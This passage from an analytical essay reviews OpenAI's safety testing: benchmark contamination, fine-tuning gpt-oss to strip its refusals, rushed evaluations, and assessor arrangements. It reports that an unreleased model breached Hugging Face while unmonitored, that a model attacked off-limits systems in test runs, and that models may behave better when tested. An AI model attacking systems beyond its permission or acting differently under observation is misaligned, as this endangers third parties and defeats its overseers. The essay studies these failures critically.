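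The benchmarks get closer to real research as they go from repairing code to training a model to replicating a whole study. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle competitions provide a clear problem, clean data and a fixed measure of success, which researchers often have to work out themselves. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that MLE-bench's emphasis on managing data and formatting submissions may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. PaperBench covers more of the work, but it starts from ideas that other researchers have already had and shown to work. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Starace and colleagues named a score at which OpenAI should act. Without one, a benchmark can show that the danger is growing but not whether a model has reached the High threshold.

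Automatic tests can also lead a lab to overestimate how much engineering work a model can take over. METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real software issues, but when METR's reviewers read a sample of its solutions, none was ready to use without changes.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models, but OpenAI later abandoned the benchmark. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led it to question whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It examined 138 tasks that o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name not mentioned in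 the task.

That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model relying only on the task descriptions would probably not have scored much above 84%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain tasks or their published solutions, presumably because these were in their training data. A higher score could therefore reflect better recall. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

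OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken too. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is higher than the estimated 70% of tasks that are sound, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. The company deserves credit for publishing both audits. But it says that results from such benchmarks inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework, and it had used SWE-bench Verified for about eighteen months before dropping it.

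MLE-bench has lasted better. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes an outside system that beat every earlier agent in its comparison across all 75 competitions, and *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (February 2026) drew on the benchmark to study AI in a spacecraft-trajectory contest. SWE-Lancer seems to have attracted less interest. The tracker LLM Stats lists only four models for it, led by GPT-5.1 Codex at 66.3%. Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that future models might have learned the public code for PaperBench's papers during training. A high score from a 2026 model would first need to be checked for this.

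The team's own publications since late 2025 are harder to identify. OpenAI signed both coding audits with only the company's name, and since August 2026 people have disagreed about whether the team still exists. The autumn's new work on OpenAI's publication page includes BioBasicsBench, 100 tasks on everyday laboratory science, and LifeVal, which covers things like finding childcare. BioBasicsBench is close to the team's old subject, but neither listing mentions Preparedness.

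### The worst case for an open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Testing only the released version would show little about what a determined attacker could do with it after retraining. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the model as an attacker might. OpenAI did this research under the Preparedness team's framework, but it is not clearly the team's own work, since the paper lists Patwardhan only among those thanked for feedback.

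They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behavior, to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they thought retraining might matter most.

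In biology the retrained model improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity the extra training helped little. Without hints, the model failed every exercise on a simulated network, usually because of general weaknesses such as poor use of time. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

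The retrained model was generally somewhat better at biology than other open-weight models. But Wallace and colleagues had not retrained those models, so the real gap was probably smaller, which supports their view that the release added little risk. They may not have reached the worst case, though, because they used fairly simple tools and limited training data. They also warn that if releases are judged only by added risk, a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could bring everyone to High without any single release appearing to be the cause.

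This is the kind of test needed to address the question about stolen weights that the team raised when it was founded. But OpenAI ran it on a weaker model than its best one, which is presumably the model a thief would want.

### Open measures and closed decisions

One can see this output as a public service. OpenAI made the benchmarks available for others to use, and its own researchers reported that Anthropic's model beat OpenAI's on two of the four. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used the cheaper version of PaperBench, which grades only the code, and *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) modeled its more than 1,100 tasks, which need no human grader, on SWE-Lancer. Chan et al. and Starace et al. also suggested how Anthropic and Google DeepMind could use their benchmarks under those companies' own safety policies.

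A less flattering reading is that most of this work measures how useful a model is rather than how dangerous it is. Miserendino and colleagues say they hope to encourage research into AI's economic impact. The objection is weaker for software and research, because the same ability to speed up AI research makes a model both useful and worrying. It is much stronger for biology and cybersecurity, where fixing bugs for money doesn't show how close a model is to the High capability threshold.

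The tests that bear on those ratings are mostly internal, and the public usually learns about them from system cards, the reports that OpenAI issues with its models. Wallace and colleagues describe them in unusual detail in their appendix. One biology test uses 52 laboratory procedures that experts wrote down from their own work and that are not available online, and 12 PhD biologists provided the human baseline. But outsiders still can't rerun most of these tests. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, it cited further evidence and additional evaluations, and none of the team's four public benchmarks could have confirmed or refuted the rating.

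OpenAI has good reasons for some of the secrecy. It withheld the tasks from the 2024 biology study to avoid helping attackers, and SWE-bench Verified showed how quickly a public test can lose its value. The company now says it will invest in privately written benchmarks, which should give better measurements but will make outsiders rely more on what OpenAI reports. For gpt-oss, it also used four biology tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and published the scores. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on those tests, a more worrying result than OpenAI's own tests had given.

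## Whether OpenAI's testing has been too short or too weak

Because outsiders can't rerun most of OpenAI's internal tests, much of the criticism has come from people who saw the testing firsthand. They have complained about how little time testers had and which version of a model OpenAI gave them. The first such complaint to become public concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, five months after publishing its first framework.

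### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety team members felt pressed to hurry because the leadership had already set the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

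A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team spent hundreds of thousands of dollars rehearsing the tests and booking human evaluators in different cities so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

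This is a fairly good defense. Because of the fallback, a bad result would not necessarily have delayed the launch, which made it easier to act on one. Even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI's rating of no more than medium risk looks right in hindsight, since the much stronger o3 stayed below High a year later. But the preparation only made the tests quicker to run. The representative himself recalled the team saying, "Let's not do it again." The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results, and a surprising result would have needed that time.

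OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, nearly three months after the model's launch, so the public waited longer for the results than the team had spent getting them. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, tested the model for dangerous autonomy and scheming only after OpenAI had released the text version.

### From months to days

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days, citing eight people who knew the company's testing processes (reposted by Goldbach as *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, 2025). Some people testing o3, which was due out the following week, had less than a week for their safety checks, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One o3 tester called the hurry "a recipe for disaster". Another tester, who had worked on GPT-4, said some of that model's dangerous capabilities were found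 only two months into testing.

METR publicly made a similar complaint, saying it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, and less than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had also used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, and it expected better scores "with more elicitation effort". OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

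The comparison with GPT-4 is probably too harsh, because it sets GPT-4's whole testing period against the shortest access anyone had to o3. In a survey that summer, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. It named METR and Apollo Research among the groups it worked with. So at least some of the assessors had started before the last week.

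METR's complaint is harder to dismiss. If the testers expect the model to do better with more effort, their scores are a lower limit on what it can do. OpenAI needed an upper limit, because its Safety Advisory Group was deciding whether o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI reported that o3 was below it in all three categories. That may well have been correct, but METR's short test adds little support.

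### What automation can speed up

OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing took less time because the company had made it more efficient, partly through automation. Heidecke, then head of Safety Systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

A shorter test may well be a better one when the work can be automated. If software can grade the answers, OpenAI can run thousands of attempts at once and have the results soon after a checkpoint is ready. An AI judge can replace expert markers, as on PaperBench. Automated attacks can also try far more ways around a model's safeguards than a team of people could.

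Studies with human volunteers are much harder to speed up. OpenAI's 2024 biology trial needed 100 participants and experts to grade their work. A company can shorten the schedule by booking everyone in advance, as the team did for GPT-4o, but it can't make the participants work faster. It also can't assume a result for one model will hold for the next.

Elicitation falls somewhere in between. A program can try a thousand prompts, but the gain often comes from someone reading the transcripts and noticing that the model keeps failing for a silly reason, such as o1's habit of quitting early on PaperBench. By 2026 models could do some of this reading themselves. That leaves expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get a model to do something dangerous, partly to find abilities that nobody has thought to test for. If the GPT-4 tester was right about the two months, this work suffers most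 from a short schedule.

Automation can explain a large part of the drop in testing time from months to days, but not all of it. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by stating in each system card how long each kind of test lasted and how many people worked on it.

### Which version OpenAI tested

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only in a limited way, with an older, less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* pointed to o3-mini's safety report, which gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

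Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the Financial Times that if OpenAI was not keeping this promise, "the public deserves to know". He worried that companies might be underestimating the worst their models could do. He gave OpenAI credit for making the promise at all, since, as *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* points out, no other company had promised as much. A few days later OpenAI published its second framework, which no longer included the promise. Adler welcomed the update overall but objected to OpenAI dropping the promise quietly.

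OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for fine-tuning and that its own methods were the best it could manage. People familiar with such tests also said they were expensive because they require outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. Despite these difficulties, four months later OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly. METR (2025) reviewed the method and sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. The review had a narrow scope, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve the published text. Even so, the gpt-oss tests make it hard to argue that similar tests were impractical for o1 or o3-mini. OpenAI seems to have judged them not worth the cost for models whose weights it kept private.

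The Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on checkpoints that it later improved before release. A former technical employee called it "bad practice" to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models.

This complaint is hard to address together with the one about time. Testers get more weeks if they start with an early checkpoint, but they need the final version to test the right model, and doing both properly means holding a finished model back. OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute suggests a reasonable compromise, with long tests on early versions and a shorter check of the final one. This works only if the versions are close, and OpenAI could support its claim that they are "basically identical" by publishing both sets of scores.

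OpenAI sometimes published system cards late or not at all. In early 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That explanation is harder to accept because the Deep Research card called that product a frontier model.

### California's law and the Hugging Face incident

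These disputes were about voluntary promises until 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said the Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

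OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. OpenAI may be right about the law, but it wrote the framework and would have done far better to clear up the ambiguity before a model reached the threshold.

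Constantin reported that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the unreleased model that breached Hugging Face that summer. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

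OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the incident. If so, it was protecting its customers' use of its models better than its own use of them. The incident also makes the Midas Project's complaint look more serious, whatever a court would say about it, because OpenAI turned out to lack safeguards against misaligned behavior inside the company. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

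Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that more days of testing before launch would not have helped here, because outside testers who see only the final checkpoint could not have caught a problem that arose so much earlier. The arguments of 2024 and 2025 were mostly about the last weeks before release, but by 2026 a model could do damage while OpenAI was still testing it.

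### Astra and the first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

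Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI's responses to Astra and to the incident overlapped. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, which interrupted some of Astra's training. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs in which its strongest models use tools, and estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored runs.

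OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The evidence shows how far automated tests can go. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have learned the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and worked out how to exploit them.

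The automated results gave cause for concern within days, much as OpenAI would have hoped. Confirming the rating took another three and a half weeks and required new test material and work by specialists beyond the benchmarks. OpenAI was also strengthening safeguards during that period, so the testing alone may have been quicker. Still, OpenAI took several times as long to reach this rating, the most serious it has ever given, as some testers had to test o3.

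OpenAI said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the model's cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one in twelve for other protections to catch, so OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. In another test, modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, a limitation Apollo Research also raises.

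OpenAI slowed down on suspicion alone, which was more cautious than the 2025 framework required. But it announced the Critical rating only when it was ready to say that the problem was under control, so outsiders had no earlier chance to ask what was missing.

OpenAI rated Astra under the 2025 definitions. In August it announced a rewrite of the framework, meant to cover training as well as release, but it gave no date for the rewrite, and it isn't clear whether the work is finished.

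Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's safety tests. This counts against the view that OpenAI's tests are a formality. In 2024, by contrast, the team had needed a fallback plan to protect a launch date in case of a bad result.

### Robinson's case for nuclear-style care

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned the same week. He argued in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was not being careful enough as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster.

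An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The spokesperson said the company was also making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Robinson's comparison fits the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI misjudged one model's abilities, and because it used the same judgment to decide whether to monitor the model, both layers of protection failed together. OpenAI now monitors all such runs, a fix in keeping with nuclear engineering practice. Robinson's complaint about pace is harder to address with technical fixes. OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes delay a model, but not that it will plan its releases around the time that safety work needs.

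### What the outside assessors may see

On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later the company published its priorities and principles for such work, which included time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November it announced agreements with four groups. Their tasks, drawn from OpenAI's and the assessors' own descriptions, differ considerably:

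| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
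| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, analyzed with Goodfire's own platform |

This is more than outsiders had for o3. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and allowed to explain publicly what limited its work. The Goodfire arrangement looks less like an audit, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it resembled contract work.

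Critics said the program fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

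OpenAI told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. A gradual start is sensible when outsiders are handling sensitive systems, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to begin in early December, and a broader assessment is planned for 2027.

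The assessments also barely address the older dispute. They concentrate on alignment and monitoring, where OpenAI failed in 2026, and none of the four groups is assigned to judge whether OpenAI's tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities are long enough. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test Astra's capabilities, but that testing is separate from these assessments.

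The publishing rules vary too. Apollo Research can publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group controls its own report and will list which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI can redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found similar behavior in another unreleased model, it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full report, but not the public.
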